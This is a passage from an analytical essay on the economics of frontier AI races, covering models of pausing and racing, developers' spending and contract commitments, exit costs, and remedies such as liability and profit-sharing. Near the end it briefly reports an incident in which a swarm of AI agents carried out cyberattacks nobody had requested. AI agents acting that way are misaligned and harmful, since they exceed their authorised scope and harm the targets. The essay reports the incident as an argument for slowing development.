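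In the earlier example of two firms competing for customers, the gain from advancing was 80 percent a year when the firms were level, and the danger grew at 40 percent a year. The right side of the new rule can't exceed 40 percent there, so the limit at 3.5 years disappears. Whether stopping makes anyone safer is therefore as important as whether a rival can see the firm stop. If the main danger comes from systems already in use, a permanent halt to development may do little to reduce it unless someone also makes those systems safer.

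### Pauses while safety research catches up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can pause and resume development. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances on its own at a speed g, which is below 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capabilities are above the level that safety research has reached, so pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up. As in the July paper, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and development costs nothing.

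The firms might both race all the time. Or they might "pace", meaning that the leader follows safety research closely enough to avoid danger, while a firm that is behind races to catch up. The simplest case is one in which the danger above the safety level is a constant λ. There are then three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
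- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing under all circumstances is not.

When the danger grows with the distance above safety, a kind of average called the effective hazard takes the place of λ.

The two cutoffs compare the danger avoided by slowing down with the profit growth given up. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) a year, because its own progress and its rival's slow by the same amount. Slowing together is worth it if the danger avoided is greater than this loss. A leader that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down. It therefore slows alone only if the danger is greater still.

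Suppose α and β are again 0.5 and 0.25, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the discount rate r is 0.3, since this model requires r to exceed α − β. The cutoffs are then 0.125 and 0.25. The table shows what each firm gets, in years of current profit, if the two start level with each other and with safety research.

| Danger per year, λ | Both race for ever | Both pace for ever | Equilibria |
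|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.9 | 5.7 | Pacing, but not racing under all circumstances |

In the middle row, both firms would gain by pacing, but one that slows down alone may lose its lead and gain nothing. In the paper's example, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up, then races again, it gets about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about three laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. In that model, they race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common limit would extend that period to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the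 limit, the others slow down only part of the way.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, firms don't pause if the frontier is too far ahead of safety research, because waiting would mean a long period of danger with no growth to compensate for it. With λ at 0.20 in the example above, two firms that are level pause only if safety research can catch up within about 15 months, and otherwise they race forever. With λ at 0.30, they are willing to wait up to about two years.

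Past racing can also keep a race going without sunk costs or exit costs. Two firms that would have paced themselves from the start can get so far ahead of safety research that neither wants to pause any more. An agreement that would hold this year might not be worth keeping in three years, even if neither firm's contracts or beliefs about its rival had changed.

Faster safety research makes pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions and racing an equilibrium under a narrower one. But if the danger rises in proportion to how far a firm is above the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

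### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Firms use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it releases it. Before the release, the rival can't see the capability, and the capability brings neither profit nor danger.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, but one starts racing in secret and its rival sees nothing for a lag of L. By the time the first new capability comes out, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which is larger when the lag is longer. The rival can respond by racing, but it can't catch up because the cheater is already going at full speed. The cheater therefore earns higher profits until disaster occurs.

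With the same numbers as before, the longest lag at which pacing can last is as follows.

| Danger per year, λ | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Hidden progress is most harmful when the danger is just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If the danger is very large, a firm won't race past the safety level even in secret, because the lead isn't worth the risk. If the danger is very small, firms race whether or not they can see each other. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

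Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. They probably understate the case for this, because in their model an unreleased system is harmless and secrecy matters only because it lets a firm build a lead. If a system can also cause a disaster while its developer uses it internally, rivals and governments have a more direct reason to want to know about it.

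### Permanent and reversible stops

Stopping first is risky when a stop is permanent, because the firm can't restart if its rival continues. In the July paper's example, a firm whose rival continues is left with 0.74 years of profit instead of 1.18. But permanence is also why no race passes τ^R when monitoring is perfect. Each firm can reason backward from the fact that the last one left will stop permanently, and once both have stopped there is nothing left to monitor.

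If pauses are reversible, a firm that slows down and finds that nobody follows can speed up again. It can also threaten to do so, which a firm that had stopped for good could not. Under one strategy in the September paper, each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either departs from this. The threat of racing can sustain permanent pacing if the danger never exceeds (1 − g)α, pacing is better for both firms than racing, and each firm sees immediately what the other is doing.

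The freedom to resume also makes restraint less secure. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms can resume, τ^R no longer limits how long a race can last, and threats to start again could prolong a race past that point as well as end one early. A pause also needs monitoring for as long as it lasts. Its advantage for a developer with high exit costs is that the developer can keep its staff, chips and customers, so K should be much smaller than for a permanent stop. This advantage depends on the pause's length, because after several years without new models, a developer may have lost many of the researchers and investors it would need to start again.

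Monitoring may also have to get faster during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to halt frontier development while their computing power continues to grow. Both save development costs during the pause, a saving that neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes. But a country that secretly resumes can use all the computers built in the meantime, so it reaches the frontier sooner and leaves the other less time to respond.

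In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. Countries can deter cheating by paying for more monitoring, but they will pay only as much as the agreement is worth to them. They reach that limit in month 19 of the pause, when the time to respond falls to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. The dates come from an illustrative scenario with very rapid progress, so they are not forecasts. The comparison with the fixed detection rate in *Racing to Ruin* is still useful, because a month's delay in noticing that a rival has resumed would be much more dangerous late in a pause than at the beginning.

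## What AI developers have committed and what they would lose by stopping

How long a developer stays in a race depends heavily on how much of its spending would end if it left. The models use an assumed figure for this, but as of late 2026, company filings contain enough detail for a rough estimate.

### Spent, owed and avoidable

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their forecasts for the whole year and gets $720 to $740 billion, up from the roughly $640 billion forecast in January. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect more in 2027. Not all of this money goes into the race. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to businesses other than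 its cloud division.

These companies have also promised large sums they haven't yet spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mostly leases yet to begin. Together these equal more than five years of its current capital spending. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had over $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Moody's, the rating agency, had earlier counted $969 billion of data-centre leases at the five largest American cloud companies, as Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports. These totals overlap, so they can't be added, and they don't show how much a company would still owe if it stopped.

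Anthropic's accounts are more useful here because the company had to describe its contracts before selling shares to the public in November. Its final prospectus lists about $900.9 billion of committed spending on computing power and infrastructure. About half is due by 2030, including $70.7 billion within a year, and the rest is due by 2045. By comparison, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

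Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts in the October version of the prospectus and whether Anthropic can end each one. The table sorts these contracts by what would happen if Anthropic gave up frontier development. Broadcom and AMD supply chips, while Nscale, Lambda and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, rent out computing capacity.

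| Spending | Amount | If Anthropic stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $9 billion | Already spent |
| Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and AMD | About $495 billion | Still owed, unless a supplier fails to deliver |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | Still owed, unless Lambda fails to secure its building or deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Mostly avoidable from early 2027 |
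| Later orders of Google's chips | $125 to $150 billion | Unclear |

Other estimates differ because they count different contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, estimates that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of $630 billion in contracts. Reuters had earlier estimated about 80 percent of $518 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. By any of these estimates, Anthropic would still owe more than $400 billion if it left the race.

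### Two contracts of almost the same size

A large commitment can be easy or nearly impossible to leave. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in the data centres where SpaceX trains its own model, Grok. According to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. News reports described this as a $45 billion deal. By October, the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can't cancel until the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

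Suppose Anthropic decides in April 2027 to stop frontier development and no longer needs this capacity. It would give notice, pay about $9 billion for three more months, and then owe SpaceX nothing, saving about $37 billion a year. By then it would have paid roughly a quarter of the $120.5 billion, so about three quarters is an avoidable cost.

Anthropic's chip contract with Google commits it to pay at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, or $1.3 billion a month if spread evenly. Anthropic owes this minimum whether or not it uses the chips, and can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract. If Anthropic stopped in April 2027, it would still owe about $99 billion.

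Anthropic owes that $99 billion whether it stays or leaves, so it isn't an exit cost and, like past spending, drops out of the forward-looking rule. But it makes staying cheaper, because using Google's chips for another year of research adds nothing to the bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Only the SpaceXAI contract, about 36 percent of that, would end soon after Anthropic left. In the basic war of attrition, a firm that could avoid only 36 percent of its costs would have a concession rate 64 percent lower than if it could avoid them all.

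Some deals do include an exit cost. Meta has guaranteed up to $28 billion of the future value of data centres that it leases. Such a guarantee lets a company take a fairly short lease, but the company must compensate the owner if it leaves and the building has lost too much value. Meta may therefore owe a payment that it would have avoided by staying. The payment is likely to be largest when other developers are leaving too, because there will be little demand for the building.

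Other companies may bear part of the loss if a developer can't pay. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that borrowed about $35 billion, bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt, so it might have to repay the lenders if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worth little. Broadcom therefore has a reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep growing.

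### What the chips are worth to someone else

Chip contracts that a developer can't cancel keep it in the race only if it has no better use for the chips. SpaceX has found one in renting chips to a competitor, and it could presumably rent out more if it stopped training Grok. SpaceX gives up that rent by using the chips itself, so their cost is still avoidable.

Anthropic could also use its research chips to serve more customers. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and its own use of Claude, and at most $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers, who brought in $16.3 billion. Anthropic told investors that demand regularly exceeded its computing power. Stopping research might therefore raise its profits in the short run.

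Chips age quickly. Alphabet expects its servers to be useful for six years and its data centres for between seven and 40. The European Central Bank has warned that much of the debt used to buy chips will outlast them, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. A developer that stopped would save the cost of replacing its chips, but might still be repaying the loans on the old ones.

The value of the chips also depends on how many developers stop. A single developer that stops while others are short of computing power should be able to rent out its chips easily. If several stopped together, they would all be trying to rent out chips at once, so each would lose more on its chips. But a joint stop would also remove the risk that a rival soon makes everyone else's models obsolete.

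### How quickly an old model loses its value

A developer that stops can keep selling its existing models, but customers may leave when rivals release better ones. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, simulated a market in which four developers compete and the leader suddenly stops all research. The value of its technology declined by about 23 percent a year relative to the frontier, and its market share fell from 25 percent to almost zero within three years.

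This is a simulation, not a measurement of what has happened to any company. The 23 percent follows from Zhang and Zhang's assumptions that technology loses 8 percent of its value each year through physical ageing and another 15 percent because the frontier advances, though they present it as confirming their theory. Something that loses 23 percent a year still has about half its value after three years, so the collapse in market share also depends on other assumptions. Customers in the simulation switch easily to a better model, while companies that have built their software around Claude may take longer.

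In another scenario, a developer that had fallen behind spent triple its previous share of revenue on research for four years and recovered only part of its market share. If that is realistic, returning after leaving would be expensive, which would give a developer more reason to stay in case its prospects improve.

We can use these rates to test whether Anthropic could afford to stop. If it cancelled the SpaceXAI contract, its other four large contracts would cost about $66 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. If its revenue then fell by 23 percent a year from $81 billion, it would no longer cover those contracts within a year. Tully expected Anthropic to have well over $200 billion in cash after its share sale, enough to pay for the four contracts for three years even with no revenue. These figures leave out wages, smaller contracts and any income from renting out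 chips. On these numbers, Anthropic could probably stop without going bankrupt immediately, but it would have trouble if customers left as fast as they do in the simulation.

Continuing is risky too. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, but it is locked into contracts with most of its suppliers. In June, it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, so signing the contracts has itself created a need to grow.

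### Share prices and staff

Anthropic's shares opened on 19 November at a price that implied a market value of about $2 trillion. Much of that value would presumably disappear if the company announced that it would stop developing frontier models. But most of the fall would reflect lost future profits, which are part of the prize, not the exit cost. A lower share price adds to the exit cost only if it causes further harm, for example by making it harder to raise money or to keep employees who are paid partly in shares.

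Founders deciding whether to stop may see this differently because they could lose a fortune, even if stopping were better for the world and not very costly for the company's suppliers or customers. At the top of the IPO's original price range, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders would keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

It isn't clear that investors would punish the larger companies for restraint. When Alphabet and Meta each raised their spending plans by about $10 billion in April, Alphabet's shares rose more than 6 percent and Meta's fell by about as much, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Alphabet had fast-growing cloud computing sales to show investors, while Meta had no cloud business. In October, Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled, but its shares fell almost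 13 percent in a day. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes worries about slowing growth in search as well as the cost of AI. These reactions suggest that investors care more about evidence of returns than about spending itself. A company with weak returns might even raise its share price by cutting back.

Staff can move to another company more quickly than chips or contracts can be transferred. When the start-up Inflection AI gave up frontier development in March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The rest of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. In August 2024, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped training its own large models.

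Exit was not blocked for either company. A larger rival paid them to leave, so their exit cost may have been negative. But the race kept their talent, because the founders and key researchers went to work for competitors. Neither company had commitments near the scale of Anthropic's, and few buyers could make a similar offer for a company worth over a trillion dollars. None of the largest developers has left the frontier in this way, which is consistent with blocked exit but also with their expecting to make money.

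### Why executives say they must keep investing

Executives usually defend their spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little carried the higher risk. In April 2026, 劉, in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, reported that the big technology companies still generally held this view.

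If a company that builds too late would lose most of its business, while a surplus data centre would only sit idle for a year or two, building too much is sensible. This reasoning compares only future costs and gains, so it isn't the sunk-cost fallacy. Pichai also argued that Google could use any extra infrastructure elsewhere.

However, executives have strong reasons to say this whether or not it is true. It justifies their earlier decisions, supports the share price, and may discourage rivals, who want to know how long a company intends to continue. Every contestant in Maynard Smith's model would claim that it would never give up, so its rivals could learn little from the claim. Executives' statements are weak evidence of their companies' intentions for the same reason.

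Developers also rarely give numbers for the returns they expect. When asked about returns in April, Zuckerberg said that Meta didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. Meta now expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says they will be profitable once the revenue grows. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls the present a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and says that Amazon can fund its plan, but being able to fund the plan doesn't make it a good investment.

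The argument that a company can rent out its surplus chips is weakest when every company makes it at once, because if the whole industry has too many chips, there is no one left to rent them.

### How well the dollar auction fits

The race resembles a dollar auction in some ways. Losers don't get back what they have spent on training models, spending forecasts have risen during the year, and every company can say that spending slightly more might put it ahead. The main differences concern the prize.

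The prize in a dollar auction is fixed, but the AI market has grown as developers have spent more. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of what each developer spends therefore makes the market larger. If a developer spends $10 billion and gains $15 billion of business from new customers, it has made a good investment whatever its rivals do.

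A company in second place also earns far more than nothing. In April, Microsoft's AI products were bringing in $37 billion a year, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, but described its lead as possibly fleeting and a winner-take-all market as unlikely. If several companies can earn large profits from models of similar quality, the gap between winning and losing, v, is much smaller than total revenue.

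On the other hand, leading models could be this close because everyone is still racing. The relevant case is a developer that has stopped, which in Zhang and Zhang's simulation soon has almost no customers. Current revenues show only that a company can do well in second place while it keeps up.

The bidders also have unusually close financial ties. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Google therefore receives some of Anthropic's spending as income, and its shares in Anthropic give it part of the prize if Anthropic wins. For both reasons, Google would lose less if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did.

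Suppliers also help fund AI developers' spending. Along with its public offering, Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC. This is a bit like a dollar auction in which the auctioneer gives a bidder money in return for a share of any winnings. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

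Whether developers can take back their bids depends on what they are bidding. In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on an AI safety forum, one participant argued that each developer would accept a little more risk of disaster to get ahead of its rival, as in a dollar auction, until both were going as fast as they could.

The other replied that a developer could do better by giving up. Suppose a team values a disaster at 0, a rival's safe success at 50 and its own safe success at 100. If it wins the race with a 99 percent chance of disaster, its expected payoff is 1. If it instead commits to stopping, its rival no longer needs to hurry and can reduce the risk to 1 percent, so the team's expected payoff is 49.5. The first commenter accepted that this makes the race different from a dollar auction, and compared it instead to a game of chicken, in which each side hopes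 the other will give way first.

Developers are bidding with both money and risk, and the reply seems right about risk. A team that has planned to skip its safety tests can decide to run them and lose only time, but it can't back out of $99 billion owed to Google so easily. The reply also assumes that the rival notices and slows down, which Fudenberg and Koh show can't be taken for granted.

### Whether the prize is worth winning

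In a dollar auction, everyone knows that the dollar is worth having. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that the same may not be true of AI. People who race to build it may be making a mistake even by selfish standards, so the fact that they are racing isn't evidence that racing benefits them. Grace compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

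Grace's main analogy for the AI race is several cities hurrying to pull in wooden horses before their enemies do, when each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city pull one in is not a good enough reason to do the same. This matters because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people, and to argue that trying to persuade rivals to slow down is pointless. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the rivals' interest, and the fact that they are racing doesn't prove that it is.

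Grace claims only that going fast is not clearly good for the racer, and I think that is correct. But today's models have already produced revenue, so a company can reasonably expect some from the next one. The doubt applies mainly to much more powerful systems, where the harm to the winner from losing control could exceed its gains. For those systems, a company would need some estimate of the danger before it could say that winning is better than losing.

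The largest prize may also not exist. Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz doubts that either the United States or China could soon build AI that gave it lasting control over the other. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get what it wanted. If both countries race for a decisive advantage and neither gets one, they could end up in a dangerous standoff that leaves both worse off. This objection applies less to companies, which can profit without dominating the world, but it does matter to any company that justifies its spending by the enormous value of being first.

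### Dearer money in the autumn of 2026

A fall in the market should have made some developers cut back if they were staying in the race only because money was cheap. Alphabet's one-day fall in October was the worst in its history and erased $500 billion of market value, according to Chittum. In the weeks before Anthropic's share sale on 18 November, worries about high valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure put pressure on chipmakers and cloud companies, The Business Times reported. Investors had also begun to demand higher interest on bonds from the big cloud companies than on bonds from other companies with the same credit rating, especially long-term bonds, according to Realtid.

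These companies now depend much more on outside money. In the year to September, the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. They and their peers had sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States by November.

So far, there is little sign that this has slowed them down. In the October results, Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its spending forecast. It cut the forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries from other companies. But all four made their forecasts before investors had reacted to the results, so the forecasts are weak evidence. The next results, in early 2027, will be a better test.

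Anthropic went ahead with its share sale despite the pressure on technology shares. It sold about 19 percent more shares than planned, at a price above its original range, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Most of the buyers had no earlier investment in Anthropic to justify, which counts against the idea that only escalation of commitment keeps people investing in the race. OpenAI has put off its listing until at least 2027, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to safety concerns, so it is weak evidence about the cost of capital.

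Higher borrowing costs may affect suppliers first. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on borrowed money to buy chips, and that if loans become more expensive, those suppliers may deliver capacity late or not at all. The race could then slow without any developer deciding to leave. Developers would still be bound by the contracts they have already signed, so higher interest rates should reduce new commitments much sooner than payments on old ones.

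### Which kind of loss the evidence supports

The figures are large enough to make it plausible that the developers have overspent as a group, but they don't prove it. If the four biggest companies spend $730 billion in 2026, with 65 percent going on servers that last six years and the rest on data centres that last 20, depreciation will be about $92 billion a year. To break even on 2026's spending alone, the companies would need to earn roughly that much each year, plus interest, after running costs. Anthropic's revenue is already running at $81 billion a year, though it pays part of this to the same four companies for computing power. The 2026 spending could pay for itself if AI revenue keeps growing quickly, but probably won't if revenue stalls after another year of even higher spending.

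There is also no good evidence yet that each developer would have been better off never entering. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused mainly by the rise in its own value. Its operating loss was $693 million over the same period and $567 million in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion. Its investors have made large paper gains. Meta is more likely to have lost by entering, because it has spent heavily without a cloud business to bring in revenue, but it is too early to tell.

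The case that continuing leaves both rivals worse off is stronger, but it depends on how dangerous the next systems will be. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down. If that danger is real and stopping together would reduce it, both rivals can lose by continuing even while their revenues grow. A developer that thinks the danger is small can look at the same accounts and conclude that the race is still worth running.

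## How escalating races end and what could make leaving easier

A war of attrition usually ends when one rival runs out of money or gives up, but the rivals can also merge, or both can stop. Which of these happens matters far more in an AI race than in a dollar auction, because a survivor that keeps developing AI also prolongs whatever danger the race was creating.

Bankruptcy takes a developer out of the race without necessarily ending its work. Its creditors will want to sell its chips and models, and the most likely buyers are its rivals. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company abandon long contracts, and suppliers can claim damages but may collect only part of them, so a developer whose contracts block its exit may be able to leave through the courts. If a developer simply gives up, its rivals keep racing and its researchers may join them, as some from Inflection and Character.AI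 did.

### British Satellite Broadcasting and Sky

A merger can end a race before either side is ruined, as it did in British satellite television. In December 1986, the Independent Broadcasting Authority chose British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), a consortium that included Granada and Pearson, to run the country's first direct satellite service. But Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation launched Sky Television first, in February 1989, on a satellite run from Luxembourg. BSB struggled with new receiver technology and didn't start broadcasting until the spring of 1990.

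The two services needed different dishes, so few households would buy both, and each company paid heavily for Hollywood films. By most accounts, Sky was losing about £2 million a week by the autumn of 1990, BSB was losing several times as much, and together they had spent more than £1 billion. Each had some reason to expect the other to give up. Sky had far more viewers than BSB, whose wealthy shareholders would have to put more money into a service that few people had bought. But Sky's parent company was struggling with its debts.

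On 2 November 1990, after about seven months of direct competition, Sky and BSB announced a merger. Each side got half of the new company, British Sky Broadcasting, but Sky's managers took charge and kept Sky's satellite system. BSB's two satellites went to Scandinavian operators. The merged company was making an operating profit by 1992.

The two sides could not recover the billion pounds, but the merger made sense because it stopped the weekly losses and let them share the prize, a near-monopoly of satellite television in Britain.

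Rivals could make such a deal on the first day, but they will wait if both are too confident of winning. Suppose two developers could merge and split a prize of 100, but each thinks that one more year, at a cost of 10, gives it a 70 percent chance of taking everything. Each then expects to net 60 by continuing and won't accept less in a merger, but there is only 100 to share. A deal becomes possible once both put their chances at 60 percent or lower. Months of losses, with neither side surrendering, presumably lowered BSB's and Sky's estimates in this way.

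AI developers would find the merger hard to copy. BSB and Sky had no other satellite rival in Britain, but a merged Anthropic and OpenAI would still face Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. Competition authorities would also probably try to block such a merger.

### Making it cheaper to leave

A buyout lowers a developer's exit cost by paying it to leave. In the earlier war of attrition, an exit cost of 200 keeps both developers in the race forever. If a buyer promised to cover 150 of that cost for whichever developer left first, the race would last ten years on average, or five if the buyer covered all 200.

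The main objection to buyouts is that developers will anticipate them. A company that expects a buyout has less to lose by entering a race, so buyouts could shorten races but also cause more of them. A buyer can limit this by covering only commitments that developers made before it announced the scheme.

Transferable contracts and resale markets make leaving easier partly by raising the avoidable cost. Anthropic owes Google its minimum payments whether or not it trains another model. If it could transfer the contract to another customer at full price, leaving would save it that money. In the earlier example of developers that had prepaid 6 of each year's 10, reselling the unused inputs cuts the average race from 12.5 years to five. Where leaving triggers a payment, as with Meta's guarantees on its data centres, finding a new tenant lowers the exit cost.

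However, the most eager buyer for a departing developer's chips may be another developer, so resale could speed up the race among those that remain. A contract could allow transfer only to customers who will run existing models and not train new ones, though the chips would then sell for less. Suppliers will also charge more for a contract that the customer can transfer.

### Liability and prize-sharing

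Other remedies change what a developer gains by going first. In Tan's example of the "suicide region", the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the leader invests 10, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. A player would rather lead than follow if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but the two players together gain from deployment only if it is worth more than 62.5.

Tan proposes a liability that falls only on the player that deploys. Since the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel out of the comparison as the shared disaster does. If the deployer owes P when its AI turns out to be unsafe, the preemption threshold in a winner-take-all race becomes

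(I + (1 − π)P)/π.

This reaches the level that is best for the two together when P is 2D, or 200 in the example.

The other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an advance promise to share very large profits from AI. The share that brings the preemption threshold up to the same level is

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40 percent here. The table compares the AI values at which a player would rather lead than follow, at which leading is better than nobody deploying, and at which the two together gain.

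| Arrangement | Leading beats following above | Leading beats no deployment above | The two together gain above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Liability of 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Liability of 200 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Follower gets 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 | 62.5 |
| Follower gets 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Tan describes both liability and sharing as eliminating the suicide region, but only sharing removes the motive to deploy at a loss. Under a liability of 200, a player still deploys when the AI is worth 70, expecting to lose 14, because it would lose 20 by following. The liability does ensure that such a deployment benefits the two players and the recipient of the payment as a group. A 40 percent share makes all three thresholds equal.

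Money already spent makes sharing harder. If both players have spent the 10, the investment term I drops out of the formula, and the follower's share has to rise to 50 percent regardless of the size of the disaster.

A winner with an overwhelming advantage could also break a promise to share its gains. Equity that rivals already hold in each other, such as Google's stake in Anthropic, is harder to take back than a promise, though competition authorities may object to it.

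The main difficulty with liability is collecting the money, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay or to sue. Tan would make the developer deposit the money with an independent custodian before deployment. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and expects liability to work best for severe but survivable accidents. A smaller deposit would still deter some deployments.

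The deposit could be much smaller than 2D. Under Tan's formula, the deployer pays only if its AI is unsafe, but a developer without a certificate would always forfeit the deposit. In the example, where the AI has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, a certain loss of 40 raises the threshold as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. For a global catastrophe, even a fifth of 2D would be more than a developer could pay.

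### From Davos to a six-week delay

Hassabis and Amodei made their remarks about a conditional pause at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Amodei added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could sort out the competition between themselves.

Neither man promised to do anything. Offering to pause if everyone else does requires no sacrifice when somebody is sure to refuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes this complaint about a similar pledge Anthropic made in June.

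OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names nobody who could enforce the promise, so OpenAI, which is still competing, can decide for itself whether a rival qualifies.

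In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

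His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

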